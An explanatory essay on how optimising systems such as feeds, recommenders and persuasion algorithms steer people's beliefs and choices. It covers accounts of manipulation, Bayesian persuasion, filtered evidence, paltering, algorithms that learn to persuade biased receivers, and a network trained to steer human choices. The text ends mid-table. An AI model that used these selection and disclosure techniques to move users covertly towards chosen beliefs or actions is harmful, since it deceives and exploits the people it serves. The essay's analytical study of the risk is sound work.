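# How optimising systems can manipulate people by selecting content that produces chosen beliefs or actions

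## Content selection, neutral environments and the kinds of influence

Software selects much of what people read, watch and hear online from a far larger stock, including what appears in social media feeds, video queues, search results and advertising slots. A system that can predict how a person will respond to each item and choose which items they see can move them towards a particular belief or action without threatening them or telling them anything false.

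François Chollet, then a deep-learning researcher at Google, described the mechanism, a feedback loop, in a 2018 essay quoted in Mind Matters' *AI Social Media Could Totally Manipulate You*. A platform records what people see and how their views change afterwards. To shift a user's views in the direction the operator wants, it shows them content that was associated with that shift among people with similar psychological profiles. It then records the result and chooses again. Chollet thought algorithms might eventually write such content from scratch for a single person. He also thought the scheme was undemanding enough that the technology of 2018 might well suffice.

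Mind Matters saw little cause for alarm, comparing content selection to the theatrical lighting and disorienting floor plans that supermarkets use to make shoppers spend more. Nobody panics about those, it argued, because shoppers can stay away. That is a fair point about the freedom to leave, but the comparison omits the feedback loop in which a system chooses what to show each person based on what that person did before. A supermarket has the same floor plan for everyone.

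### Selectors and neutral environments

A *selector* is a system that chooses which content, reward or message a person receives next. Its *target response* is the belief, preference or action that its objective rewards, such as a click, a purchase or a change of opinion. To predict responses, it needs a *user model*, a learned or assumed description of how a person reacts to inputs.

The ordinary social media feed is a selector whose target response is engagement. Brown (2026) describes its stages in *Recommended Selves*, a philosophical article about recommender systems. Moderation first removes items that break the platform's rules. A quick filter then reduces the remaining items, which may number in the millions, to about 500 that might interest the user. A ranking formula scores each of these, and a final pass reorders the list so that, for example, one creator does not fill the top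 of it. In the simplified formula that Brown reproduces, a predicted share has ten times the weight of a predicted like and a predicted comment has three times the weight, while probable clickbait, low-quality news and fake accounts lower an item's score. So no real platform optimises for engagement alone. The user model is based on how similar users engaged with similar posts. Age, location and social ties help to establish which users are similar, but past behaviour matters most.

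The contrast with a neutral environment is easy to state formally. Write h for the person's history, C for the pool of available items and R for the target response. A *neutral environment* draws an input x from some distribution D that takes no account of what x will do to the person:

x ~ D, with D independent of the predicted effect on R

A selector picks the item with the highest expected target response, given the history:

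x* = argmax over x in C of E(R | x, h)

The same post can appear in a neutral environment or in one that selects content to influence the user, but the reason it appears is different. Burr, Cristianini and Ladyman (2018), in *An Analysis of the Interaction Between Intelligent Software Agents and Human Users*, place commercial software in the second category, writing that the agent between users and content "is not designed to be neutral about outcomes of user choices".

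Even a neutral environment influences people. A crime report selected at random can still frighten its reader. A surgeon has to describe an operation somehow, and some evidence suggests that patients choose it more often when told it has a 90% survival rate than when told it has a 10% fatality rate. Some defenders of nudges (small, deliberate changes to how a choice looks, which leave all the options open) conclude that picking the more effective wording cannot be manipulative, since some wording was unavoidable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised 2026) disputes this with the example of a crowded subway car. Passengers are bound to bump into one another, but that does not entitle one of them to bump a rival for the same job out of the door just as it closes.

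Neutral sources influence people too, so a selector's influence can be measured only against a *baseline*, or comparison condition. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) lists several: random recommendations, a reverse-chronological feed, a competitor's recommender and no platform. There is no reason to expect these to produce the same estimate of the selector's influence.

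### A worked illustration

How much can choosing add? The numbers below come from no experiment and serve only to show the arithmetic.

Suppose that each item in a pool shifts a person's opinion towards or away from the target, and that these true effects are normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 point. The selector has only predictions of these effects. The predictions and the true effects are jointly normal with a correlation of r = 0.5, so the predictor is mediocre, accounting for a quarter of the variance.

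One random item moves people 0 points on average. Now let the selector take the item with the highest prediction out of n. Under joint normality, an item whose prediction lies z standard deviations above the average has an expected true effect of r × σ × z, where σ is the spread of the true effects. The expected effect of the top pick is therefore

r × σ × m(n)

where m(n) is the average size of the largest of n draws from a standard normal distribution.

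| Items in the pool | m(n) | Expected shift, r = 0.25 | Expected shift, r = 0.5 | Expected shift, r = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 0.6 | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 0.8 | 1.6 | 3.2 |

Halving the predictor's accuracy, r, halves the shift, and at r = 0 the selector does no better than chance, however much content it has. The shift is also proportional to the spread of effects, so selection achieves little if every item has about the same effect. Pool size matters much less. Going from 10 items to 100 adds about half a point, and going from 100 to 1,000 adds less than 0.4. A perfect predictor with ten items does almost as well as the mediocre one with a thousand. An operator who already has a few hundred candidates per user, as the feeds in Brown's account do, would gain more from a better user model than from more posts.

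These are averages. With a pool of 100 and r = 0.5, roughly one top pick in twelve still moves the person the wrong way.

The calculation makes two simplifications that call for caution. First, it covers a single exposure, and whether the effects of many exposures add up, fade quickly or provoke resistance is an empirical question. Second, r is the correlation with what an item *causes*. A feed may predict clicks very well but predict very poorly what would change people's minds, since much of its success can come from guessing what they already like.

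### Looking one step ahead, or many

The selector in the illustration is *myopic*, meaning that it optimises only the immediate response. *Reinforcement learning* trains a system by having it try actions and adjusting it towards those that bring more reward over time. When the reward is counted over weeks, an item that does badly today can still increase the total if it makes the person easier to engage later. The result may be a *preference shift*, a change in what the person wants caused by what the selector showed them. Carroll and colleagues point out that no recommender can get someone addicted in a single step, but a capable one could work towards it over many steps.

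Optimising for short-term engagement also causes problems. Clickbait and enraging posts do well on immediate engagement, and platforms have had to deliberately rank them lower. Platforms moved to long-term measures partly to fix this, but Carroll and colleagues note the irony that these measures make room for slower strategies, which outsiders will find harder to detect. Myopic training, which rewards only immediate results, doesn't rule out such strategies either. If engineers keep retraining and retuning a myopic system, and keep whichever version earns the company the most over the year, their choices can favour strategies that work over the long term.

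### Coercion, persuasion and deception

*Coercion* removes a person's options or attaches a threat to them. Recommenders mostly do neither. *AI Systems and Respect for Human Autonomy* gives the example of Spotify, which recommends songs but does not make anybody play them. A listener whose favourite niche genre is missing from the catalogue suffers from a lack of variety, not from coercion. In a more borderline case, someone depends entirely on a search engine to find out what their options are, and the operator hides some of them to serve its own objectives. Carroll and colleagues think one could speak of coercive power here.

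Rational persuasion works by giving reasons openly. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes it as using honest and rational arguments so that people authentically endorse their new beliefs. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) uses "persuasion" more broadly, for any influence directed at changing a belief or behaviour, which includes manipulation.

*Deception* means deliberately causing a false belief, and it does not require a false statement. For example, someone who wants to keep a friend off a plane can tell the friend about real recent crashes. Much steering, however, involves no deception. Burr and colleagues say that a recommender does not deceive when it uses emotional associations or social cues to get a user to click on an item that is worse for them, because it does not misrepresent the options. A selector can also assemble true items into a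 one-sided picture, and a theorem from economics shows that this can sway even a perfectly rational reader.

*Manipulation* is the remaining kind of influence, which works neither by force or threat nor by openly giving good reasons. *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) treats deception as a special case of it, as do Carroll and colleagues. But defining manipulation only by what it excludes is too broad. Dressing up for a job interview is neither a threat nor an argument, and hardly anyone would call it manipulation. Philosophers have tried to identify what else manipulation requires.

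### Three accounts of manipulation

Susser and colleagues treat concealment as the defining feature of manipulation, which they describe as intentionally and covertly influencing people's decisions by targeting and exploiting their decision-making vulnerabilities. An influence is covert if its targets are not aware of it and could not easily become aware of it by trying to work out what was affecting them. This account suits digital platforms well because users' data trails expose their vulnerabilities, including personal ones such as money trouble or a bad week, and an interface that changes in real time can exploit them. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026), a study of chatbots, focuses on a hidden goal rather than hidden influence, and describes manipulation as covert optimisation for an undisclosed objective to which the user has not consented.

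But some manipulation happens openly. Klenk (2022) collects examples in *(Online) Manipulation*. In one, a worker competing with a recovering alcoholic for a promotion drinks in front of the colleague, offers drinks and praises drunkenness, making no secret of the purpose. The colleague relapses and loses the promotion. In another, Zaire, an expert in targeted advertising, sees more and more advertisements for baby products as her thirtieth birthday approaches. She knows exactly how and why they reach her and does her best to ignore them, but she begins to doubt her decision not to have children.

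Susser and colleagues suspect that in cases of open temptation or guilt-tripping, somebody usually tried to hide the strategy and failed. They add that once people know about an influence, they can take it into account like any other. This reply explains the clumsy seducer but not the rival with the bottle, who never tried to hide anything, and Zaire's knowledge did not protect her. Klenk has a further objection, which doesn't depend on intuitions about cases. If manipulation has to stay hidden to count, a car salesman's ploy stops being manipulation the moment the buyer sees through it. Whether the salesman manipulates would then depend on how alert the customer is, and the natural remedy would be to train customers. Susser and colleagues can partly answer this objection, since their text makes *attempted* covertness central and reserves success for cases where the target stays unaware,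 but that doesn't account for cases where nobody tried to hide the influence.

Other views define manipulation by its effect on the target's reasoning. The simplest version says that manipulation bypasses reason altogether, as people imagine subliminal advertising does. Hardly any real cases would then qualify, because even guilt trips and flattery give their targets something to reason about. But if "bypassing reason" covers any non-rational influence, graphic warnings about smoking become manipulative. The philosopher Robert Noggle proposed a more exact account in 1996. On his account, beliefs, desires and emotions have norms, and a manipulator tries to make someone's fall short of them. A belief falls short if it is false, an emotion if it does not fit the situation, and a pattern of attention if it dwells on what matters less to the choice at hand. The norm for attention applies most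 directly to selectors, which can fill a person's view with accurate but marginal material.

Nagging is the best counterexample. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, a teenager who pesters a parent for a new phone need not induce any false belief or misplaced emotion, and the same is true of plain peer pressure. Noggle's 2025 "Mistake Account" attempts to cover these cases by holding that pressure works when and because the target gives in against their own better judgement, which is itself a mistake. But a parent who buys the phone to get some peace may have judged correctly that peace was worth the price.

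Accounts of manipulation also differ over whose norms determine whether an induced belief or feeling is faulty. *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation* (Werner, 2024) classes Noggle's account as influencer-centred. Some philosophers who hold such accounts ask whether the influencer *regards* the induced state as faulty. By this test, someone who sincerely believes the falsehoods they spread is not manipulating anyone, and the test can't be applied to a ranking formula, which has no beliefs. Others ask whether the state is in fact faulty. That test can be applied to machines, but someone then has to decide which of the users' beliefs and feelings were mistaken.

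Klenk's own proposal does not require inspecting the target's mental states. It holds that a manipulator aims to get someone to do, think or feel something by a certain method, and disregards whether that method reveals to the person any reasons they have for it. Klenk first called this disregard carelessness, but the word suggested that manipulators are lazy, when many are painstaking. Klenk (2024) therefore renamed it indifference in *Rethinking Manipulation*, and also let functions take the place of intentions. Klenk's example is YouTube's "watch next" recommendations, whose function is to keep people watching. A video is chosen because it does that, not because it gives the viewer a reason to watch. For Klenk, even a politician who reasons soundly with voters is a manipulator if they do so only because sound reasoning polls best.

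This account fits selectors best, but for the same reason it covers too much. On this account, a shopkeeper who arranges a window to bring people in, without caring whether it reveals their reasons to buy, manipulates them. So does almost every feed that ranks by predicted engagement, including one that shows cooking videos to a contented cook. Klenk accepts the first result because he thinks manipulation need not be wrong, and concedes that keeping the category from covering all of generative AI remains a key challenge. But if manipulation need not be wrong, calling a system manipulative no longer establishes that it is objectionable.

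### Four axes

Carroll and colleagues sort existing definitions of manipulation along the four axes of incentives, intent, covertness and harm, rather than proposing a new definition. For each axis, they ask how one would measure it in a machine and what goes wrong if a definition relies on it alone.

A system has an *incentive* for a behaviour if that behaviour would raise its reward, whether or not the system ever learns it. A recommender may have an incentive to make its users more predictable, for example, because predictable users are easier to engage. Researchers can look for incentives before deployment, usually with causal influence diagrams, by tracing whether a path from the system's actions to its reward runs through the user's state. Finding an incentive does not establish manipulation, since limited data or training may keep the system from acting on it. Manipulation is also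 possible without an incentive, because a newly initialised system with random settings could behave as manipulatively as any other by chance, though this is extremely unlikely.

Intent distinguishes systematic influence from accidents. Carroll and colleagues use the word without implying a mind. In their sense, a system intends a behaviour if one can understand it as reasoning or planning about how the behaviour affects some objective. Under one test they cite, a system intends a result if it had alternatives, could observe the result, foresaw that its action would bring the result about, and benefited from it. By that test, a feed that ranks articles by predicted clicks intends the clicks but not the drift in political opinion that the clicked articles cause, because it neither observes nor predicts opinions. A definition of manipulation that requires intent would therefore exclude some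 of the effects that worry people most, and there is no agreement on how to measure intent in systems whose internal models nobody can read. But without that requirement, a harmful and covert act that a system tried once, while exploring at random, would count as manipulation.

Covertness is the degree to which people are unaware of how a system is trying to change them. Carroll and colleagues think it is probably a prerequisite for manipulation. They argue that people who know of an influence are being persuaded if they assent to it and coerced if they do not. Zaire's case does not fit this scheme well. She knew of the influence and did not assent, but nobody threatened her or took away an option, so calling it coercion stretches the word considerably. It is also unclear what has to be hidden. Users may be unaware of the ranking rule, of how engineers trained it, or that any ranking is happening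 at all. Surveys are a poor way to find out, because asking people whether a system changed them encourages them to say yes.

Most people ultimately care about harm, but manipulation can be benign. For example, making organ donation the default on a form raises registrations through inertia, and many would call that a good result. Some researchers have proposed ignoring harm and counting all intentional influence as manipulation. That definition would include a tutoring program that orders mathematics exercises so that pupils learn more, even though the program would be useless if it did not influence them. A definition that includes harm requires comparing how the person fares with how they would have fared without the system. The person's starting point cannot serve as the baseline, because people change anyway and a news reader should end the day with different beliefs. Estimating how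 people would have changed without the system is better, but choosing that baseline is still a value judgement. If users would have grown more polarised without a recommender, then a recommender that keeps them moderate departs from the baseline, and measuring the departure cannot settle whether it harmed them.

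## Steering a rational judge with true information

A prosecutor wants as many convictions as possible. The judge wants every verdict to be right, knows what the prosecutor wants and how the investigation works, and never makes an error of reasoning. The prosecutor must by law report every result. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) showed that the prosecutor can still influence the judge through the choice of investigation alone. In the paper's example, the judge knowingly convicts twice as many people as are guilty.

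The prosecutor is the selector here, and a conviction is the target response. The user model is simple and assumed to be exactly right. The judge revises beliefs using Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability given new evidence, and convicts if guilt is at least as likely as innocence.

### The prosecutor's test

The prosecutor and the judge both know that 30 of every 100 defendants are guilty. This starting probability of 0.3 is the *prior*. The judge scores one point for a right verdict and none for a wrong one, and so convicts when the probability of guilt is above 0.5. At exactly 0.5 the judge is indifferent and is assumed to convict. A slightly more accurate test would break the tie, and the prosecutor would lose almost no convictions.

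The prosecutor decides which witnesses to call and which forensic tests to order, and the result either flags the defendant or clears them. Flagging every guilty defendant plainly suits the prosecutor, so the only real choice is how many innocent ones to flag as well. If the test flags a share q of the innocent, a flagged defendant is guilty with probability

0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7q)

The probability that a flagged defendant is guilty stays at 0.5 or above as long as q is no more than 3/7. Within that range, the share of defendants convicted is 0.3 + 0.7q, so the prosecutor maximises convictions by setting q to 3/7. If q were any higher, the judge would acquit everybody. At q = 1/2, for example, a flagged defendant is guilty with a probability of only 46%.

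With q at 3/7, the test flags all 30 guilty defendants and 30 of the 70 innocent ones. The judge knows that half of the flagged defendants are innocent, and convicts all 60.

| Investigation | Convicted | Guilty but acquitted | Innocent but convicted | Right verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 30 | 0 | 70% |
| The prosecutor's choice | 60 | 0 | 30 | 70% |
| Full disclosure | 30 | 0 | 0 | 100% |

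The judge decides 70% of cases correctly, the same share as with no investigation, so only the prosecutor benefits from the information. But the test changes the errors, so that of every 100 defendants, 30 innocent people go to prison instead of 30 guilty people going free. This judge considers the two errors equally bad, which few real judges would. A judge who thought convicting the innocent was worse would require a higher probability of guilt, so the prosecutor would have to run a more accurate test.

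Nobody lied to the judge, threatened the judge or hid anything, so an account of manipulation that requires concealment does not cover the case, while one based on indifference to the judge's reasons probably does. Whether the judge was harmed depends on the baseline. The prosecutor's choice leads to 30 more wrong verdicts than full disclosure would, but it leaves the judge no worse off than no investigation would. The same is true for rational receivers in general, because they could always ignore what they learn. Kamenica and Gentzkow conclude that if persuasion in the real world systematically harms the people it targets, limited rationality may be part of the explanation.

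### Choosing a spread of beliefs

The example is one case of a general method. Evidence turns the prior into a *posterior*, the belief that a person holds after seeing it. The prosecutor's test produces a posterior of 0 for 40% of defendants and 0.5 for the other 60%, and these average out at the prior:

0.4 × 0 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3

Bayes' rule requires the posteriors from any test to average out to the prior. Kamenica and Gentzkow proved the converse, that for any spread of posteriors with this average, some test produces it. The sender can therefore choose the spread of beliefs that benefits them most, then work out a test that produces it. Here, half of flagged defendants are innocent, 60% of all defendants are flagged and 70% are innocent, so the test must flag an innocent defendant with probability 0.5 × 0.6 / 0.7 = 3/7.

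The best spread can be found from a graph of the prosecutor's payoff against the judge's belief in guilt. The payoff is 0 until the belief reaches 0.5, where it jumps to 1. A string stretched tightly over the top of the graph would run straight from the origin to the corner at 0.5 and stay level from there. Economists call the string's path the concave closure, and the procedure *concavification*. The height of the string at the prior is the highest expected payoff the sender can achieve, in this case 2 × 0.3 = 0.6. Selective information helps the sender if the string is above the graph at the prior; otherwise, the sender can do no better than stay silent.

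The prosecutor gains because of the corner in the graph. The judge acquits at 0.3 and would still acquit at 0, so the prosecutor loses nothing by driving the belief down to 0 for 40 defendants, and doing so makes it possible to raise the belief for the other 60 just enough for the judge to convict. In an optimal scheme, people who take the action the sender likes least are generally certain that it is right, while people who take an action the sender prefers are only just willing to take it. Kamenica and Gentzkow give the example of a car salesman who tells some customers frankly that the car is not for them. This makes the salesman credible to the remaining customers, ideally just enough for them to buy.

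A persuader has much less to gain when the decision changes smoothly with the evidence. In another of Kamenica and Gentzkow's examples, a lobby group commissions a study to influence a politician, who sets a policy on a continuous scale to match the best estimate from the evidence. Because the policy moves in proportion to that estimate, no study, however slanted its design, can shift the *average* policy. The lobby does best with either a fully revealing study or none, depending on how far its own ideal policy varies with the facts. Industry-funded studies nevertheless seem to favour the industry more often than independent ones do. Kamenica and Gentzkow suggest that this may be because the intended audience is not fully rational, the lobby cannot commit to honest reporting, or real payoffs differ from the simple ones in the example.

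A selector can therefore shift a rational receiver's actions systematically, but not their beliefs. The prosecutor raises convictions from 0 to 60%, while the judge's average belief in guilt, taken over all the cases that the prior describes, stays at 30%. Beliefs can still move the wrong way in a single case. For the 30 innocent defendants whom the test flags, the judge's belief in their guilt rises from 30% to 50%. But no selection rule can reliably push a person towards a chosen belief unless that person makes a mistake.

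### Five reports out of ten

Suppose a reader thinks a claim is as likely to be true as false, and ten independent reports bear on it. Five are favourable, each with a likelihood ratio of 2:1, meaning it is twice as likely to turn up if the claim is true as if it is false. The other five are unfavourable, with the ratio reversed. The reports cancel out, so a reader who sees all ten stays at 50%.

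A feed shows the reader only the five favourable reports, all of them genuine. If the reader takes them for a fair sample, each report doubles the odds. The odds rise from 1:1 to 32:1, and the reader's belief rises from 50% to about 97%.

The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007), in *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?*, explains what has gone wrong with a similar puzzle. A coin lands heads either two thirds or one third of the time, with equal probability. Someone flips it ten times and says, truthfully, that the fourth, sixth and ninth flips came up heads. How likely is it that the coin favours heads? Yudkowsky's answer is that it could be almost anything, because it depends on how the speaker chose which flips to mention. Three possible rules give these results for the reports and for the coin:

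| How the speaker chooses | Belief after five favourable reports | Belief after three heads |
|---|---|---|
| Picks which items to show before seeing the results | 97% | 89% |
| Shows that number of favourable items whenever there are enough | 81% | 59% |
| Shows every favourable item and hides the rest | 50% | 6% |

Under the last rule, a listener who knows that there were ten flips can work out that the other seven came up tails, so a true statement about three heads becomes strong evidence that the coin favours tails. Similarly, a reader who knows that the feed shows every favourable report need not change their belief at all. Yudkowsky's general point is that a listener should update on the fact that a speaker following a particular rule made a statement, and not just on the statement itself.

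The constraint that protected the judge's beliefs does not hold for a reader who assumes the reports are a fair sample. This reader sees only favourable reports, so their belief can only rise. Even if the claim is false, about three in ten reports favour it on average, and three are enough to raise this reader's belief to 89%.

Yudkowsky illustrates the problem with a "clever arguer", whom the owner of a box hires to persuade buyers that it contains a diamond. The arguer may say only true things but can leave things out. In an earlier post, *The Bottom Line*, the arguer's written conclusion is evidence only of which owner paid more, whereas a curious inquirer's conclusion depends on what the boxes are like. The arguer can still provide useful evidence. If a stamp is more common on boxes with diamonds, it remains evidence of a diamond when a hired advocate points it out. Yudkowsky also warns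 against using "that argument was filtered" as an excuse to dismiss whatever one dislikes.

In a comment under the post, Yudkowsky describes how a listener's belief should change as an arguer makes a case. The belief starts at 50% and rises with each point, since each point rules out the possibility that the arguer had no more to offer. It drops sharply when the arguer stops, because the listener then knows that there was nothing else. Users of a social media feed rarely get this last piece of information. The feed draws on millions of posts and does not run out, so users can infer very little from the number of favourable items about how many unfavourable ones exist.

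### When silence gives the answer away

Selecting information may be pointless if rational readers can see through the selection. The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each made a version of this argument in 1981, Milgrom in *Good News and Bad News*. In their argument, a seller cannot lie about a product but may stay silent, and buyers assume the worst about whatever the seller withholds.

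Suppose product quality runs from 1 to 10, with each value equally likely, and any seller can prove their product's quality for free. If buyers treated silence as a sign of average quality, 5.5, every seller with a 6 or better would disclose. The silent sellers would then range from 1 to 5, with an average of 3, so those with a 4 or a 5 would disclose too. That leaves 1 to 3, with an average of 2, so the seller with a 3 has a reason to disclose, as does the seller with a 2 in the next round. Only the seller with the worst product stays silent, and buyers can infer its quality from the silence. Economists call this process *unravelling*.

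The argument only works if buyers know that the seller holds the information, know which way the seller wants to push them, and draw the right conclusion from silence. Proof must also be easy for the seller to provide. If some sellers simply have no evidence, buyers can't distinguish them from sellers who are silent because they have bad news. A reader of a feed is badly placed on nearly every count. They do not know how many relevant posts there were, and they may have no idea that the system is pushing them towards anything in particular.

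People also fall short of rational judgement in simple settings. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, had participants play a sender-receiver game in the laboratory. Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information, and many receivers were not sceptical enough about what they had not seen, unless they got repeated feedback. How much senders withheld was closely related to how they expected receivers to act, and on average those expectations were accurate. In effect, the senders had a decent user model, which predicted that they would benefit from withholding unfavourable information.

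### True statements that mislead

*Artful Paltering* (Rogers, Zeckhauser and colleagues, 2017) defines *paltering* as the active use of truthful statements to create a false impression. It differs from lying because the statements are true, and from omission because the speaker actively says something.

In one of their experiments, 550 online participants imagined that they were selling a used car that had twice failed to start in the past year. A buyer asked whether the car had ever had problems. Some participants chose between the truth and a lie. Others chose between the truth and a palter, which was that the car drove very smoothly and had started without trouble the week before at −5 degrees Fahrenheit. Seventy-one percent of those offered the palter used it, compared with 55% of those offered the lie, even though the lie gave them an 80% chance of a one-dollar bonus and the palter only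 60%. Participants also rated the palter as far more ethical, at 4.1 on a seven-point scale compared with 2.1 for the lie. But across the experiments, people who found out they had been deceived judged a palter about as harshly as a lie.

Rogers and colleagues class paltering, the use of true statements to mislead, as deception. Is a feed also deceptive if it shows five favourable reports and lets the reader assume they are a fair sample?

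There is a good case for saying yes. The reader comes to believe, falsely, that these five reports are typical of the evidence, and the jump to 97% depends entirely on that belief. A reader who learns how the feed picked its reports falls back to 50%, so the effect depended on not knowing the selection rule. The judge in the courtroom, by contrast, knows everything about the prosecutor's test and still convicts 60% of defendants.

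The weaker of two objections to calling such a feed deceptive is that it never claimed to show a fair sample. Everybody knows that advertisements leave out bad reviews, and few people call that lying. If readers fail to correct for something they know about, the error is arguably theirs. But knowing that a feed selects its content is much less informative than knowing the rule it uses, and Jin and colleagues' receivers corrected too little even in a simple game. The stronger objection is that deception has to be deliberate. In the Harvard Gazette's *Deceiving with the truth* (2014), Todd Rogers describes a palterer as someone who "knowingly leads the listener to a false conclusion". A feed that ranks by predicted clicks does not fit that description, because it does not predict opinions.

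Whether this is deception therefore depends on why the system picked those five reports. If its objective rewards the change in belief, and it has learned that one-sided samples produce such changes because readers treat them as representative, then it reaches its target partly through the reader's mistake. This is deception in every sense that matters for a machine. If it picked the reports for clicks and the change in belief is a by-product, "deception" is the wrong word. The reader's belief ends up at 97% either way, which is a reason not to make protection depend on whether the selection counts as deception.

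### Commitment and hidden tests

The courtroom result depends on strong assumptions. The prosecutor must be able to commit to a test and to reporting its outcome, both sides must start from the same known prior, and the prosecutor must know exactly what would make the judge convict.

Commitment is sometimes realistic. Kamenica and Gentzkow point to clinical trials, which researchers must register before enrolling anyone, and to *Brady v. Maryland*, the 1963 US Supreme Court ruling that obliges prosecutors to disclose material evidence favourable to the accused. Another example is a school that improves its students' job prospects by issuing only coarse grades. The school may know each student's ability perfectly well, as long as employers know how it turns ability into grades. *Bayesian Persuasion and Information Design* (Kamenica, 2019) discusses this example in more detail.

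A feed's ranking formula resembles a grading policy, since it applies one rule to many cases, but users generally don't know the rule. This secrecy helps the operator only against users who guess the rule wrongly, and would gain nothing against rational ones. Kamenica and Gentzkow proved that a sender who can commit to a rule does at least as well as in any other communication game with a rational receiver.

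Dai, Fudenberg and Pei (2026), in *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure*, relax the commitment. Their sender runs one public experiment, as before, but can then run more in private and reveal only the results that help. The receiver does not know how many extra experiments the sender can run. The motivating case is drug companies, which have to register some trials before approval. Merck, for example, delayed releasing data from later trials that linked its painkiller Vioxx to heart problems.

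The receiver's uncertainty about how many experiments the sender can run can hurt the sender. If the receiver knew that the sender could run exactly three more, the sender could run three uninformative ones and publish them all, proving that nothing was hidden. Without that knowledge, the receiver can never rule out a hidden result and so discounts what the sender says. In Dai and colleagues' illustration, the receiver takes a moderate action once the probability of a good state reaches one third, and a stronger action at two thirds. If the prior is below one third, the sender's best public experiment leaves some receivers believing that the probability is exactly one third. The sender would then be tempted to run a private test and publish it only if the result was good, to get the stronger action. Receivers who foresee this hesitate to take even the moderate action. When the receiver is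 uncertain enough, the sender's payoff is lower in every equilibrium than it would be under full commitment.

The prosecutor does not face this problem. By Dai and colleagues' test, it arises only at beliefs where the sender could gain by revealing more, and the prosecutor's scheme produces none. When the judge puts the probability of guilt at 0, no further evidence can bring a conviction, and at 0.5 the judge already convicts. With only two possible verdicts, the original result still holds under the loss of commitment that Dai and colleagues consider.

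### Receivers whom the sender does not know

The last assumption, that the prosecutor knows the judge, looks fragile. Because the prosecutor's test raises the judge's belief in guilt to exactly 0.5, a judge who secretly requires 0.51 acquits everyone. A cautious prosecutor who aims for 0.6 still gets convictions for half of all defendants. Robertson generalises the courtroom example to a loss-averse judge, one who minds losses more than equal gains, and finds that persuasion likewise becomes impossible if the prosecutor underestimates the aversion.

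Pan, Tambe and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Persuade a Biased Receiver*, study people who react too little to evidence. Their receiver moves only a fraction α of the way from the prior to the belief that Bayes' rule would give. To bring such a judge from 0.3 to 0.5, the evidence has to justify a belief of

0.3 + 0.2/α

Applied to the courtroom, with a prosecutor who knows α, the formula gives these figures:

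| Weight on the evidence (α) | Belief the evidence must justify | Convicted | Right verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (fully rational) | 50% | 60% | 70% |
| 0.5 | 70% | 43% | 87% |
| 2/7 | 100% | 30% | 100% |
| Below 2/7 | Impossible | 0% | 70% |

The stubborn judge does better than the rational one because weak evidence won't move this judge, so the prosecutor has to supply strong evidence. At α = 2/7, only the whole truth is enough. No evidence can move a judge who is more stubborn than that, and such a judge is again right 70% of the time.

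Pan and colleagues mainly ask whether a sender who does not know α can learn it from the receiver's actions alone. The sender can learn it quickly because evidence that is slightly too weak loses the whole case, which is much worse than the small waste from evidence that is slightly too strong. The algorithm begins with strong evidence and weakens it in small steps until the receiver refuses. It then returns to the last level that worked and continues with far smaller steps. The total loss, compared with a sender who knew α from the start, grows with log log T, where T is the number of rounds. Log log T rises by less than 60% when T goes from a thousand to a billion. Pan and colleagues prove that no method has a better rate.

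So the sender's ignorance about the receiver protects people only briefly, if the sender meets the same person often enough and that person's α stays fixed. The model also leaves out people who overreact, such as the reader who took five hand-picked reports for a fair sample, because α cannot exceed 1.

A second source of information offers more protection. A judge at exactly 50% would gain a great deal from one, because almost any further evidence would improve some verdicts. *Learning to Persuade Privately Informed Receivers* (Vurankaya and Topcu, 2026) considers customers who consult a review site before deciding whether to buy from a platform that cannot see what they read. The platform can still learn what the site might have told them by varying its own message and watching how often they buy. Each sudden jump in that frequency corresponds to one possible report from the site, and the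 size of the jump shows how likely that report was.

Learning is much slower in this case. The guaranteed limit on total loss grows roughly as T to the power 3/4, so the platform needs about sixteen times as many rounds to halve the guaranteed average loss per round. The time needed to compute the final scheme grows exponentially with the size of the problem. The platform must also know the prior, the customers' preferences and how many different signals the outside source can send, and the source must not change.

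All of these models assume that everyone assigns probabilities to the same list of possible states of the world. The economist Karthik Tadepalli, in a forum post also titled *Bayesian Persuasion*, expects that writing down such a list would be practically impossible for most real questions. Cheng and You (2025), in *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, applied the theory to ordinary arguments, using language models as both sender and receiver. They used reinforcement learning to reward the sender for moving the receiver's stance on a disputed claim, and even a small model with 3 billion parameters became considerably more persuasive. Their check against human judgement was limited to having 45 people read 149 transcripts and assess the simulated receiver's decisions, and nobody tried to persuade the people themselves.

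## A reward schedule trained to steer people's choices

The models of persuasion above assume how the receiver behaves, whereas Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, learned this from data. They trained one neural network to predict how people choose in simple games and a second to steer the first, then let the second control what human volunteers experienced. In the main experiment, people chose the option the second network was steering them towards 70% of the time, although both options carried the same number of rewards.

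### Two options with equal rewards

*From choice architecture to choice engineering* (Dan and Loewenstein, 2019) introduced the task. On each of 100 trials, a participant picks one of two options and learns whether it paid a one-cent reward, but not whether the other option would have. Before each choice, the selector decides whether to put a reward on both options, one or neither. Over the session, it must put exactly 25 rewards on each option. The target response is choosing the option that the experimenters picked in advance.

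The limit of 25 prevents the selector from rewarding the target every time and the other option never. The selector can choose only the timing of the rewards, and about 6 × 10^46 schedules satisfy the rule. A common-sense schedule puts the target's rewards at the beginning and the other option's at the end, relying on first impressions. Dan and Loewenstein call this *choice architecture*, the established term for nudging people by psychological rules of thumb. They wanted to know whether *choice engineering*, which uses a quantitative model of how people choose, would do better.

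They first tried it on simulated people who followed Q-learning, a simple model of learning from rewards. A Q-learner keeps an estimate Q of what each option pays. After each choice it moves the estimate for the chosen option part of the way towards the outcome r, which is 1 for a reward and 0 for none:

Q ← Q + η(r − Q)

Here η sets how far the estimate moves. The Q-learner picks the option with the higher estimate more often, and its estimate for the other option stays where it was. Against these simulated people, the schedules produced the following shares of target choices:

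| Schedule | Fixed in advance | Adapts to each choice |
|---|---|---|
| Rule of thumb | 55% | – |
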